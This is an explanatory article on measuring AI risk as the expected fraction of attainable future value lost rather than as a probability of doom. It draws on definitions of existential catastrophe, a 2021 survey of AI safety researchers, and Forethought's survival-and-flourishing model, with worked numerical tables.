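# Expected fraction of future value lost as a graded measure of AI risk

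## What a probability of doom leaves out

The expected fraction of future value lost measures how much a risk damages the long-run future. It is the probability-weighted average of how far each possible future falls short of the best one humanity could realistically reach. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) more often state their own probability that AI causes human extinction or some comparably bad and permanent outcome, informally called "P(doom)".

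Two forecasters can agree on the probability of doom and still expect to lose very different fractions of future value. Suppose Ana and Omar both put the probability of human extinction at 10% and regard a future without humanity as worth nothing. Ana thinks that if humanity survives, the future will reach 90% of the best attainable value, while Omar thinks it will reach 20%. Expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so Ana multiplies the 90% chance of survival by 0.9 and gets 0.81, while Omar multiplies it by 0.2 and gets 0.18. Ana therefore expects to lose 19% of attainable value. Omar expects to lose 82%, of which 72 percentage points come from futures in which humanity survives.

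Both put the probability of extinction at 10%. Omar's P(doom) depends on whether a permanent shortfall of 80% counts as "comparably bad" to extinction. If it does, his P(doom) is 100%. If it doesn't, his P(doom) is 10%, which leaves out most of what he expects to go wrong.

Caring about this difference takes some concern for the very long run. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future matter greatly, or matter most, in the most important decisions people make today. Part of the case for it uses the same kind of arithmetic. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) notes that existential catastrophes are so large that lowering their probability by even a tiny amount could plausibly have very high expected value. "Existential catastrophe" is the established term for the event behind P(doom), and an existential risk is a risk of one. Greaves wrote the paper because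 writers on the subject don't agree on what the term covers.

Two people can agree on the chance that AI kills everyone and still disagree about how much value would be lost, because they may value what replaces humanity differently. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of an online debate about whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which humanity survives, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that most existential risk from AI, in expectation, doesn't lead to human extinction. He added that many of the cases in which humans do die out probably shouldn't count as extinction for the purposes of that debate, because an intelligence that originated on Earth would still be acting in the universe. Greaves similarly would not automatically call it a catastrophe if other beings replaced humans and either had the properties that make humans matter morally or went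 on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied it to risks where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted these outcomes into four classes, and only the "bang", a relatively sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life, has extinction in its definition. In a "crunch", human life goes on but humanity never develops into what Bostrom calls posthumanity. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity is reached, but it is an extremely narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule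 degree.

Pessimism like Omar's has been part of the concept from the start. One of Bostrom's shrieks is a world in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and the future reflects only that group's idiosyncratic values. But he acknowledged that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Suppose, for example, that a large part of what makes a posthuman world good is that it contains as many as possible of the people alive now. Then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of those people would be dead by then unless life extension or cryonics saved them. Bostrom did not settle whether a good posthuman world depends on this. He also gave a forerunner of P(doom), writing that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four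 classes together and does not separate futures with no value from futures with some.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, noted that Bostrom defined "existential risk" in a couple of ways even within the 2002 paper. In 2013 Bostrom settled on a fuller wording, in which an existential risk threatens either "premature extinction" or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves observes, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, so the catastrophe is for extinction to come early.

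The word "permanent" causes more trouble. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests the definitions on two imaginary dictatorships. In the first, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth with no chance of escape and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Anyone who equates existential catastrophe with extinction has to date the catastrophe to the eruption, although the regime did the worst of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly dates it to the start of the regime. The second case is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to prevent it. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes, the loss will not have been permanent.

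They attributed the problem to the fact that "potential isn't binary", and so defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Entering the dictatorship qualifies, because most of the expected value is lost at that point. If the remaining hope of escape later disappears, that is another existential catastrophe, because it removes most of what was left. If humanity does escape, expected value rises sharply again, and they called such an event a "eucatastrophe", a word borrowed from Tolkien.

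Toby Ord later went back to the language of potential, describing existential risks in *Existential risk* (2020) as those that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Greaves treats this as essentially Bostrom's definition in fewer words. Extinction needs no separate mention, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord also uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's Earth-originating intelligent life.

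Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised people who mean extinction to say "extinction risk", and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* repeats the advice. The term "P(doom)" goes against this advice because a listener can't tell from it whether the speaker means extinction or existential catastrophe.

### Value lost in fact and value lost in expectation

Greaves sorts these proposals by whether they judge an event by how things turn out (ex post) or by the prospects it leaves at the time (ex ante), and by whether they measure the loss in potential or expected value.

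On an ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves defines that value as the amount that would disappear if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Because it is a difference between two scenarios, fractions of it don't depend on any privileged zero point. Nobody can know at the time whether a catastrophe in this sense has happened, since a world dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse in a decade. The definition can also count a small good deed as an existential catastrophe. Helping somebody across the road might change who later meets whom, and so who is born, and lead a century later to permanent tyranny. Greaves thinks one could accept this result, since it doesn't imply that anyone should have spent resources on preventing the good deed, but she finds it at least arguably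 strange. The obvious repair is to count only losses that were reasonably predictable, which is already close to an ex ante definition.

The ex ante version replaces value with expected value. Write V for the value of a future, p for the probabilities before the event, p_C for the probabilities once we suppose that the event C occurs, and p_X for the probabilities once we suppose that humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Greaves then counts C as an existential catastrophe if

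$$E[V, p] - E[V, p_C] > \alpha \,(E[V, p] - E[V, p_X])$$

The left side is the drop in expected value that C brings. The bracket on the right is the drop that immediate extinction would bring, and α is the fraction of that drop that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says 50% would also be reasonable. She considers this vagueness a virtue because the concept is vague in the same way.

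The word "suppose" can be read in two ways. Greaves imagines that AI has permanently locked in a dictatorship, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally hopes for a successful revolt until they discover the truth. If p_C means the probabilities after learning of C, expected value drops sharply at the moment of discovery, so the discovery itself counts as the catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the takeover did the damage. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which tracks what C would cause and ignores what C would merely reveal. Discovering the lock-in doesn't cause it, so on this reading the discovery doesn't reduce expected value. Similarly, a forecaster's P(doom) can jump after bad news even if nothing catastrophic happened that day.

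Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that an evaluator's evidence supports, so two people with different evidence may correctly reach different verdicts on the same event. She concedes that this has an odd consequence. If a tyranny became permanent in 2010 and everybody has known it since, today's evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value of the future. One has to use the probabilities from before the takeover to call it a catastrophe.

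Greaves considers three things "potential" could mean. The first is the value of the best future that remains possible. If a dictatorship leaves a 1% chance of its overthrow, the best possible future is as good as before, so on this reading no potential has been lost, even though nearly all the expected value has. The second is the value we should expect if humanity followed the best available course of action. Many of the scenarios that worry people are bad precisely because humanity won't follow that course, so this reading leaves out too much. The third is expected value itself, and Greaves concludes that definitions in terms of potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions in terms of expected value.

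The equivalence needs one qualification. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them, after which everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the drop in expected value matches that of extinction, yet the loss is over by 2200. Excluding such a case requires an explicit condition that the loss be permanent, which Bostrom included. Greaves thinks the condition may be worth adding, since the real cases of concern all lower the value of the whole future.

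For somebody in Omar's position, the choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of words. He estimates that the future's expected value starts at 0.18 of the best attainable. If history then settles permanently at 0.20, expected value has risen slightly. No event has destroyed a large fraction of it, so by the expected-value definition there has been no existential catastrophe, even though 80% of the attainable value never arrives. Greaves describes the general case, in which some development would make the future far better, but the future without it would still be far better than extinction. If everyone was nearly certain all along that the development would not come, its absence is not a catastrophe, though its arrival would be a eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed that Bostrom's wording suggests the opposite, because it compares humanity with the most optimistic potential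 it could reach, so that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe.

A probability of existential catastrophe can leave out Omar's loss, either because the loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe or because it never takes the form of an event.

### Where people put the threshold

All of these definitions except bare extinction leave open how much must be lost. Bostrom wrote "drastically", Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote "a large fraction", and Ord wrote only of destroying potential. A 2021 survey gives some idea of how differently people interpret such terms. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future as a whole would be worth "drastically less" than it might have been. He asked this about two causes: humanity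 not doing enough technical AI safety research, and AI systems not doing, or not optimising for, what the people deploying them wanted or intended. For the first, he asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that put a huge effort into the problem, something like ten thousand top researchers working together for two hundred years before human-level AI arrived, and not with a world that had been given a perfect AI program.

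The survey ran from 3 to 26 May and went to about 117 people. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four of them (about 38%) replied.

| Cause of the loss | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
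| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |

Individual answers varied widely around these averages. One respondent gave about 2% to both questions and another gave more than 95% to both. Answers also differed by affiliation. On the question about deployers' intentions, respondents from MIRI averaged 80%, while those who named another organisation averaged about 28%. Bensinger warned that people's views may have influenced whether they replied, and that some may have been swayed by an online argument he had started on the subject, or by knowing where he worked. With only 44 replies, all from people who had chosen this field, the results can't settle how large the risk is, but they are better evidence of how experts respond to the wording.

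Several of them told Bensinger that they had struggled with it. A respondent who gave 20% to both questions found "drastically less" confusing, because it could describe a future that is great but could have been drastically better still, or one in which we destroy the world. That respondent had split the difference, and would have gone lower for destruction alone and higher for the great-but-improvable future. Somebody else gave 50% to the question about intentions, then explained that this included worlds in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer was more like 15%. Another 50% included the possibility that human preferences are so incoherent that an AI could only mould them into something arbitrary and then satisfy the result; this respondent wasn't sure that it was a central example of lost value. (A separate survey of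 a partly overlapping group, which spelled out Bostrom's 2013 definition, got a median of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.)

After Bensinger published the results, a reader asked whether the threshold of "drastically less" was relative or absolute. A future 99.9% as good as it could have been sounds fine in relative terms, but a tenth of a percent of something astronomically large is still astronomically large. Bensinger replied that he had meant a large relative change. He said that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe on its own, but losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would be. The reader found that debatable, since some longtermists might consider 90% of the possible value basically a win. Bensinger was willing to call it a win compared with the risks that now seem largest, but he still counted it as an existential catastrophe.

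Another participant had always understood the term to mean a near-total loss, one that leaves the future at perhaps 10% or less of what it could have been. A 10% loss would then be a "trajectory change", which may be very important but isn't existential. This participant quoted Ord, who left the thresholds vague but wrote that after such a catastrophe most of our potential is gone and "very little remains". Bensinger went back to Bostrom's later work and concluded that Bostrom's view was closer to Ord's than to his own, but he kept his preference. He had often wanted to distinguish sharply between losing 40% of the future and losing 0.4%, but had seldom needed to distinguish between losing 90% and losing 40%. He suggested "hyperastronomical catastrophe" as a new name for losses of 5% or more.

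An answer of 30%, the median for the question about intentions, is compatible with very different expected losses, even leaving aside futures worse than extinction, so that no loss exceeds 100%. Suppose "drastically less" means a loss of more than 10%. The expected loss is about 3% if the bad futures each lose barely more than that and the rest lose nothing, but about 37% if the bad futures lose everything and the rest lose just under 10%. If the threshold is 90% instead, the expected loss can be anything from 27% to 93%.

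Bensinger defended leaving the word vague. If failures with advanced AI almost always mean losing 98% or more of the future's value, it makes no difference whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. This defence rests on a substantive assumption that futures of middling value are unlikely. If success also secures nearly all of the future's value, the probability of doom is close to the expected fraction of value lost. Omar's expectations are the kind this assumption rules out.

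By the end, Bensinger agreed that a number would have been better, partly because it would have made expected-value calculations easier. Participants suggested two ways of getting one. The more cautious was to keep asking for probabilities but fix the threshold, perhaps at several points between 1% and 99%, to see whether safety researchers' answers change as the threshold moves. The reader who had raised the problem suggested dropping thresholds and asking people what fraction of the future's value they expect to be lost. Ana would then answer 19% and Omar 82%, without first having to decide what counts as doom.

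## Expected fraction of value lost

The answers that Ana and Omar would give, 19% and 82%, come from one formula. Write V for the value of the future, E[V] for its probability-weighted average, and V* for the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. If extinction has value 0, the expected fraction of value lost is

$$L = 1 - \frac{E[V]}{V^*}$$

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that he has no sharp line between drastic and moderate drops. He said he often thinks about the fraction of humanity's potential we should expect to lose. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also used expected value, but they compared it before and after an event. L compares expected value with a ceiling, so it includes losses that no event causes, such as Omar's.

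The formula is only as clear as the definitions of V, its zero point and V*. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives the fullest definitions in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, some co-authored, from the research organisation Forethought.

### What a value between 0 and 1 means

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use gambles to define the values of futures between extinction, set at 0, and the best feasible future, set at 1. They compare a guarantee of a given future with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The gamble is better when p is close to 1 and worse when p is close to 0. The future's value is the p in between at which the two are equally good. For example, a future has value 0.3 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

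Equal increases therefore count equally, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55 or from 0.9 to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great" above 0.5 and "near-best", or a "eutopia", above 0.9, but these thresholds do not affect L.

Many people would assign a high value to a wonderful future until they saw the corresponding gamble. If most futures are worth less than 0.6, we should hope for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of any of those futures, including many that seem truly wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this isn't intuitively obvious. MacAskill also distinguishes hoping for a gamble from choosing it. Someone could think the gamble has better prospects and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

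The method works only for moral views that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for ranking uncertain prospects by expected value. There are four of them:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
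- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse their order.

A view that satisfies all four conditions can give every future a number such that the better prospect always has the higher expected number. As with temperature, the zero and the size of the unit are free choices, and fixing two points on the scale settles the rest. Completeness is the condition that a reasonable person is most likely to reject. Someone who thinks that a small civilisation of saints and a vast civilisation of contented hobbyists can't be ranked has no single L, although they might still have a range.

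For everyone else, the axioms let us read L as a probability. Omar's expected value is 0.18, so he should consider humanity's uncertain future exactly as good as an 18% chance of the best feasible future and an 82% chance of extinction. Although he thinks extinction is only 10% likely, he should rate our prospects as low as someone does who thinks it is 82% likely and expects the best feasible future otherwise.

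### Whose value counts, and what counts as zero

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, measures value by how much better or worse the universe is because of intelligent life that originated on Earth. This includes a civilisation of AI systems that began on Earth, even if humans aren't in charge or no longer exist. The value of such a civilisation could be very large or negative.

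Judging how much it adds requires a moral view. MacAskill writes as though one moral view were correct, but he notes that people who reject objective moral facts can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Either way, both V and V* depend on the view. In an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill, a happy, free and abundant society that stays within our solar system is worth 0.0001 on one utilitarian view and 0.8 on two others. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still report losses of nearly 100% and of 20% for the same future.

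The supplement also treats what happens before 2100 separately, on the longtermist assumption that almost all expected value lies much later. The deaths of everyone now alive would therefore barely affect L, except through the loss of the future that would have followed. MacAskill doesn't claim that only long-run value matters, and he notes that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

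The essays define the zero point slightly differently. *The Basic Case* sets it at the total extinction of Earth-originating life, and *No Easy Eutopia* sets it at the end of the human population with no morally valuable successor. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other species might meet neither definition, since the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that nonhuman life would eventually develop a civilisation if only humans died out. Scoring human extinction alone as 0 therefore probably overstates the loss somewhat. An AI that killed humanity and then kept control of the planet would prevent another civilisation from developing.

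The possibility of aliens further complicates the choice of zero point. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our corner of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. If they would have used some of the same resources well, our taking those resources adds less value to the universe than it seems to. Forethought models this by subtracting the same amount from the expected value of the future and from the value of the best feasible future, which lowers the ratio of the first to the second. For example, if the expected value is 0.5, the best feasible value is 1, and the amount subtracted is 0.1, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and L rises from 50% to 56%.

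An AI takeover could be much worse than extinction if the AIs spread worthless structures through space, because they would crowd out aliens who might have done something good there. To keep the value of such a takeover near zero, Forethought suggests moving the baseline, so that an outcome's value is measured relative to a takeover by non-sentient AIs that spread through space in pursuit of some valueless goal, such as making paperclips.

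### The ceiling

"Attainable" could mean anything the laws of physics allow, or only what we are likely to manage. Moorhouse and MacAskill choose a standard between these, placing the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. Only one future in ten thousand is better, and those futures have values above 1, so their loss is negative.

The exact percentile is a convention, but it affects the result. One of their toy models makes the value of the future the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. They take the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, which gives a ceiling of about 0.48 and a loss of about 93%. At the 99.99th percentile, the ceiling would be about 0.64 and the loss about 95%. Measured against the theoretical maximum of 1, the loss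 is 97%. Moving from the lowest ceiling to the highest raises L by only about four percentage points, but it roughly halves the share of value we can expect to obtain, from about 7% to 3%.

The percentile also depends on whose probabilities are used. The supplement refers to "your" distribution over value, while *No Easy Eutopia* specifies a well-informed one. MacAskill explains in a footnote to the collected edition that if the ceiling came from a reader's current beliefs, the reader could never discover that they had been wrong about it. So the ceiling comes from the perspective of someone who knows much more than we do but still can't predict chaotic processes. Around the 1920s, for instance, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If value grows in proportion to resources, the best feasible future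 had always been that much better than people had estimated.

The ceiling must stay fixed when comparing actions, as it does in MacAskill's approach, because recalculating it can make a harmful decision seem to reduce the loss. Suppose a decision lowers the expected value of the future from 0.432 to 0.36 and also ruins the best possibilities, so that the value of the future at the 99.99th percentile falls from 1 to 0.6. With a recalculated ceiling, the expected share of the best feasible value would rise from 43% to 60%, even though the expected value of the future had fallen.

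When the value of the best feasible future (the ceiling) is uncertain, averaging the fractions lost gives a different answer from calculating the loss from the averages. Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to be 1 unit, of which we will get 0.8, or 100 units, of which we will get 10. The losses are 20% and 90%, which average 55%. But the expected value is 5.4 units out of an expected ceiling of 50.5, a loss of about 89%. The second method fits expected-value reasoning better, because it gives more weight to the case where more is at stake. A survey asking for "the fraction you expect to lose" would probably collect some answers of each kind.

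### A worked example

The probabilities and values in the following table are illustrative and don't come from a survey or forecast. In "Permanent rule by a few", a small group keeps control of the world forever. In "Mediocre lock-in", humanity survives and perhaps prospers, but settles permanently into a state far short of what it could have reached.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value | Contribution to loss |
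|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| Permanent rule by a few | 10% | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Mediocre lock-in | 45% | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.315 |
| Near-best future | 30% | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.015 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.432 | 0.568 |

Each outcome adds its probability times its value's shortfall from 1 to the expected loss. Mediocre lock-in accounts for 0.315 of the total loss of 0.568, or more than half. Extinction and takeover together account for 0.148.

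A person with these beliefs could report a P(doom) of 15% by counting extinction and takeover, 25% by adding permanent rule by a few, or 70% by also adding a permanent shortfall of 70%. L is 56.8% in every case. L also doesn't depend on whether the takeover counts as survival. On Forethought's definitions, humanity fails to "survive" only if the future ends up within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a takeover worth 0.02 counts as a very poor kind of survival, which MacAskill admits can be unintuitive.

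The value assigned to the mediocre future has a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9, with every probability unchanged, increases the expected value to 0.702 and reduces the loss to 0.298. By comparison, moving the whole 5% chance of extinction to the near-best future would reduce the original loss by less than 0.05. Mediocre lock-in remains a bigger source of loss than extinction and takeover combined until its value passes about 0.67. The mediocre future's value is also among the hardest numbers in the table to estimate because it depends on ethics as well as on what the future will contain, so someone could change it from 0.3 to 0.9 without learning anything new about AI.

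### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures might contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. These futures have negative values, which can also be defined using gambles. For example, an outcome has value −1 if an even gamble between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

If one percentage point of probability moves from the near-best future in the table to an outcome of value −1, the near-best future contributes 0.2755 to expected value and the new outcome contributes −0.01. Expected value falls to 0.4125 and L rises to 0.5875. The new outcome has a shortfall of 2, or 200% of the best feasible value, so it adds twice as much to the loss as the same probability of extinction would.

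On some moral views, the worst futures have much more negative values. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate three utilitarian views, placing the worst feasible future at −1 on two of them and at −10,000 on the third, which limits how good the world can be but not how bad. With −10,000 in place of −1, the same one percentage point lowers expected value to about −99.6 and raises L to more than 10,000%. On that view, moving a 1 in 23,000 chance from the near-best future to the worst one would reduce the expected value in the table to zero.

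MacAskill takes a position between these extremes. In draft work he estimates that, given uncertainty between moral views, suffering and other bads deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of comparable goods. A future with as much suffering as the best feasible future has happiness would then have a value between about −4 and −10, and a 1% chance of it would put L between 62% and 68%.

If L exceeds 100%, it is no longer a fraction in the ordinary sense. Expected value is then below zero, so any gamble between extinction and the best feasible future is better than the prospect we face. Preventing extinction would also make things worse in expectation if the futures it saved resembled the average of the others. Anyone who reports a single figure for L should say whether it includes futures worse than extinction, because an L of 60% could come from many mediocre futures or from a small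 chance of a terrible one.

### Shortfall, the effect of AI, and the damage from one failure

The loss of 0.568 is the total shortfall from the best feasible future, whether or not AI causes it, and some of it would exist even if nobody ever built advanced AI. People who talk about "the value we lose to AI" may mean this shortfall, the difference in value between a future with advanced AI and one without it, or the damage from a particular failure such as a misaligned takeover. The table below calculates all three for the same beliefs, with the added assumption that the future would have an expected value of 0.35 without advanced AI.

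| Quantity | Compared with | Expected value there | Expected value with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | The best feasible future | 1 | 0.432 | 0.568 lower |
| Effect of AI | A world without advanced AI | 0.35 | 0.432 | 0.082 higher |
| Damage from takeover | The same world with no risk of misaligned takeover | 0.478 | 0.432 | 0.046 lower |

On these numbers, we should expect to lose more than half of attainable value in a world with advanced AI, but AI still makes the future better in expectation, because the expected loss without it would be 0.65. A world without AI might do worse because other dangers remain, or because it never develops the technology that the best futures need. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* includes extinction, disempowerment and dystopia among the risks of AI, and a utopian world among the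 opportunities. A large L therefore doesn't by itself show that humanity would be better off without AI. A gain of 0.082 also doesn't show that developers should press ahead as they are, since a slower or more careful route to AI might be worth 0.5.

Comparing the worlds with and without AI requires using the same ceiling for both. Suppose the best feasible future without AI is worth only 0.5 on the original scale, and the world without AI achieves 70% of that. Measured against its own ceiling, it loses 30%, which looks much better than the 56.8% lost in the world with AI. But it contains less value, 0.35 compared with 0.432, and its loss looks smaller only because its ceiling is lower.

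The damage from a single failure is harder to work out, because it depends on what would have happened instead. Misaligned takeover contributes 0.098 to the shortfall in the five-outcome table, but preventing it would recover that much only if every resulting future were as good as the best feasible one. The damage from takeover is 0.046 if its 10% probability is spread over the other four outcomes in proportion to their existing probabilities, 0.028 if it all goes to mediocre lock-in, and 0.093 if it all goes to near-best futures. Bensinger's survey question about safety research specified its comparison world for the same reason.

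Christiano gave an estimate of this kind in the AXRP interview, where he guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He seems to have been comparing our prospects with what they would be if alignment weren't a problem. With the illustrative numbers, removing the risk of takeover raises expected value from 0.432 to 0.478, so that risk makes the future just under 10% worse.

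We can infer very little about L from an estimate like his. Ana and Omar both put the probability of extinction at 10%, so both believe this risk makes the future 10% worse in expectation, but Omar expects far more of the attainable value to be lost than Ana does.

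## Survival and flourishing

An expected loss of 82% could come almost entirely from extinction or from disappointing futures in which humanity survives. *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, by MacAskill and Phil Trammell, separates these losses by treating the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of near-zero value. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future. Omar puts S at 0.9 and F at 0.2, and their product is the 0.18 he expects humanity to obtain.

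### Deriving the model

MacAskill and Trammell consider only value after 2100. They begin by averaging over the two ways this century could go:

$$E[V] = P(\text{survive})\,E[V \mid \text{survive}] + P(\text{not survive})\,E[V \mid \text{not survive}]$$

By definition, not surviving leads to a future worth about zero, so the second term drops out.

Humanity could also survive this century and destroy itself in a later one. Write q for the probability that humanity, having survived this century, keeps surviving for something like a billion years. If almost all expected value lies in the far future, a civilisation that dies out after a few centuries achieves almost nothing by comparison. Only the futures that last make a real contribution:

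$$E[V] \approx S \times q \times F$$

Strictly, F is the expected value of a future that survives both periods. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change q, so q scales the value of every available action equally. Dropping it leaves S × F and doesn't change which action is best.

Dropping q understates the loss. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the product is 0.08 and L is 92%. If humanity has only an even chance of surviving the later centuries, the expected value is 0.04 and L is 96%. The examples below treat later survival as certain.

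Readers questioned this assumption in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), the post that announced the series. One argued that the real goal is lasting security, which is much harder than surviving one century. MacAskill replied that later risk reduces the value of raising S and of raising F by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison. He added that actions that reduce later risk would mostly look like work on flourishing, such as making human decisions wiser. Another reader countered that settling other planets could greatly reduce the risk of extinction without making human decisions any wiser.

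MacAskill and Trammell set the threshold for survival at 0.1 percentage points rather than zero because a misaligned AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. If the threshold were zero, preventing a takeover would count as work on flourishing. Treating futures below the threshold as worthless introduces little error. When S is 0.8, they add at most 0.0002 to an expected value of 0.08.

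### Why the loss in a category differs from the gain from fixing it

MacAskill uses 0.8 for survival and 0.1 for flourishing (F) as his main illustration and says these are close to his own views. He and Moorhouse argue that F is low because near-best futures are a narrow target and people are unlikely to home in on it.

Humanity has a 20% chance of not surviving, which would lose all future value and so contributes 0.20 to the total expected loss of 0.92. It has an 80% chance of surviving, but those futures lose 90% of attainable value on average, which contributes the other 0.72.

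As with takeover in the five-outcome example, guaranteeing survival wouldn't recover the whole 0.20, because the rescued futures would be worth only 0.1 on average. Expected value would rise from 0.08 to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise expected value to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. MacAskill points out that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of not surviving.

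Together the two gains come to 0.74, which leaves a loss of 0.18. We can recover this only by solving both problems, because in futures where humanity wouldn't have survived, it has to survive and then flourish. The 0.18 therefore counts toward the gain from whichever problem we solve second.

| Order | Gain from the first fix | Gain from the second fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, then flourishing | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
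| Flourishing, then survival | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The ratio of 36 therefore compares the gain from solving only flourishing with the gain from solving only survival. If the other problem were already solved, solving flourishing would add 0.90 and solving survival would add 0.20, a ratio of only 4.5. Splitting the shared 0.18 equally gives flourishing 0.81 and survival 0.11, a ratio of about 7.

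The order matters because S and F are multiplied. An extra percentage point of survival raises expected value by 0.001 when F is 0.1, but by 0.005 when F is 0.5. Someone who expects efforts to improve the future to succeed therefore has more reason to prevent extinction.

All three comparisons favour flourishing because S is greater than F in each. Fixing flourishing alone gains S(1 − F) and fixing survival alone gains (1 − S)F, so the first gain exceeds the second by S − F. For Ana, who puts both S and F at 0.9, each fix would gain 0.09. For Omar, fixing flourishing would gain 0.72 and fixing survival 0.02, which happens to be a ratio of 36 again. Someone who agrees with MacAskill that F is 0.1 would have to put the risk of a near-zero future above 90% before fixing survival gained more. MacAskill accepts that his argument doesn't hold for people with a very high P(doom).

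### The range of ratios

Nobody is likely to solve either problem completely, so MacAskill and Trammell also compare small improvements. One method adds a percentage point to each number. Starting from 0.8 and 0.1, an extra point of S gains 0.001 and an extra point of F gains 0.008, so the ratio is 8. The other method removes 1% of each problem, cutting the risk of not surviving from 20% to 19.8% and the shortfall in flourishing from 90% to 89.1%. The gains are 0.0002 and 0.0072, so the ratio is 36, the same as for complete fixes. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the second method, which follows Cotton-Barratt's definition of a problem's scale. It gives more weight to flourishing than the first method does, because removing 1% of a larger problem is a larger improvement.

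The table below shows their figures, recalculated for the three pairs of values they use to mark a reasonable range, and adds the main illustration.

| S | F | Ratio for one extra percentage point | Gain from removing 1% of the survival risk | Gain from removing 1% of the flourishing shortfall | Ratio for removing 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
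| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

In the last row, Forethought prints the gains as 0.0001 and 0.9801, and the collected edition repeats them. Both are 100 times too large because they are the gains from solving each problem completely, whereas the other rows give the gains from removing 1%. Their ratio, 9,801, is still correct.

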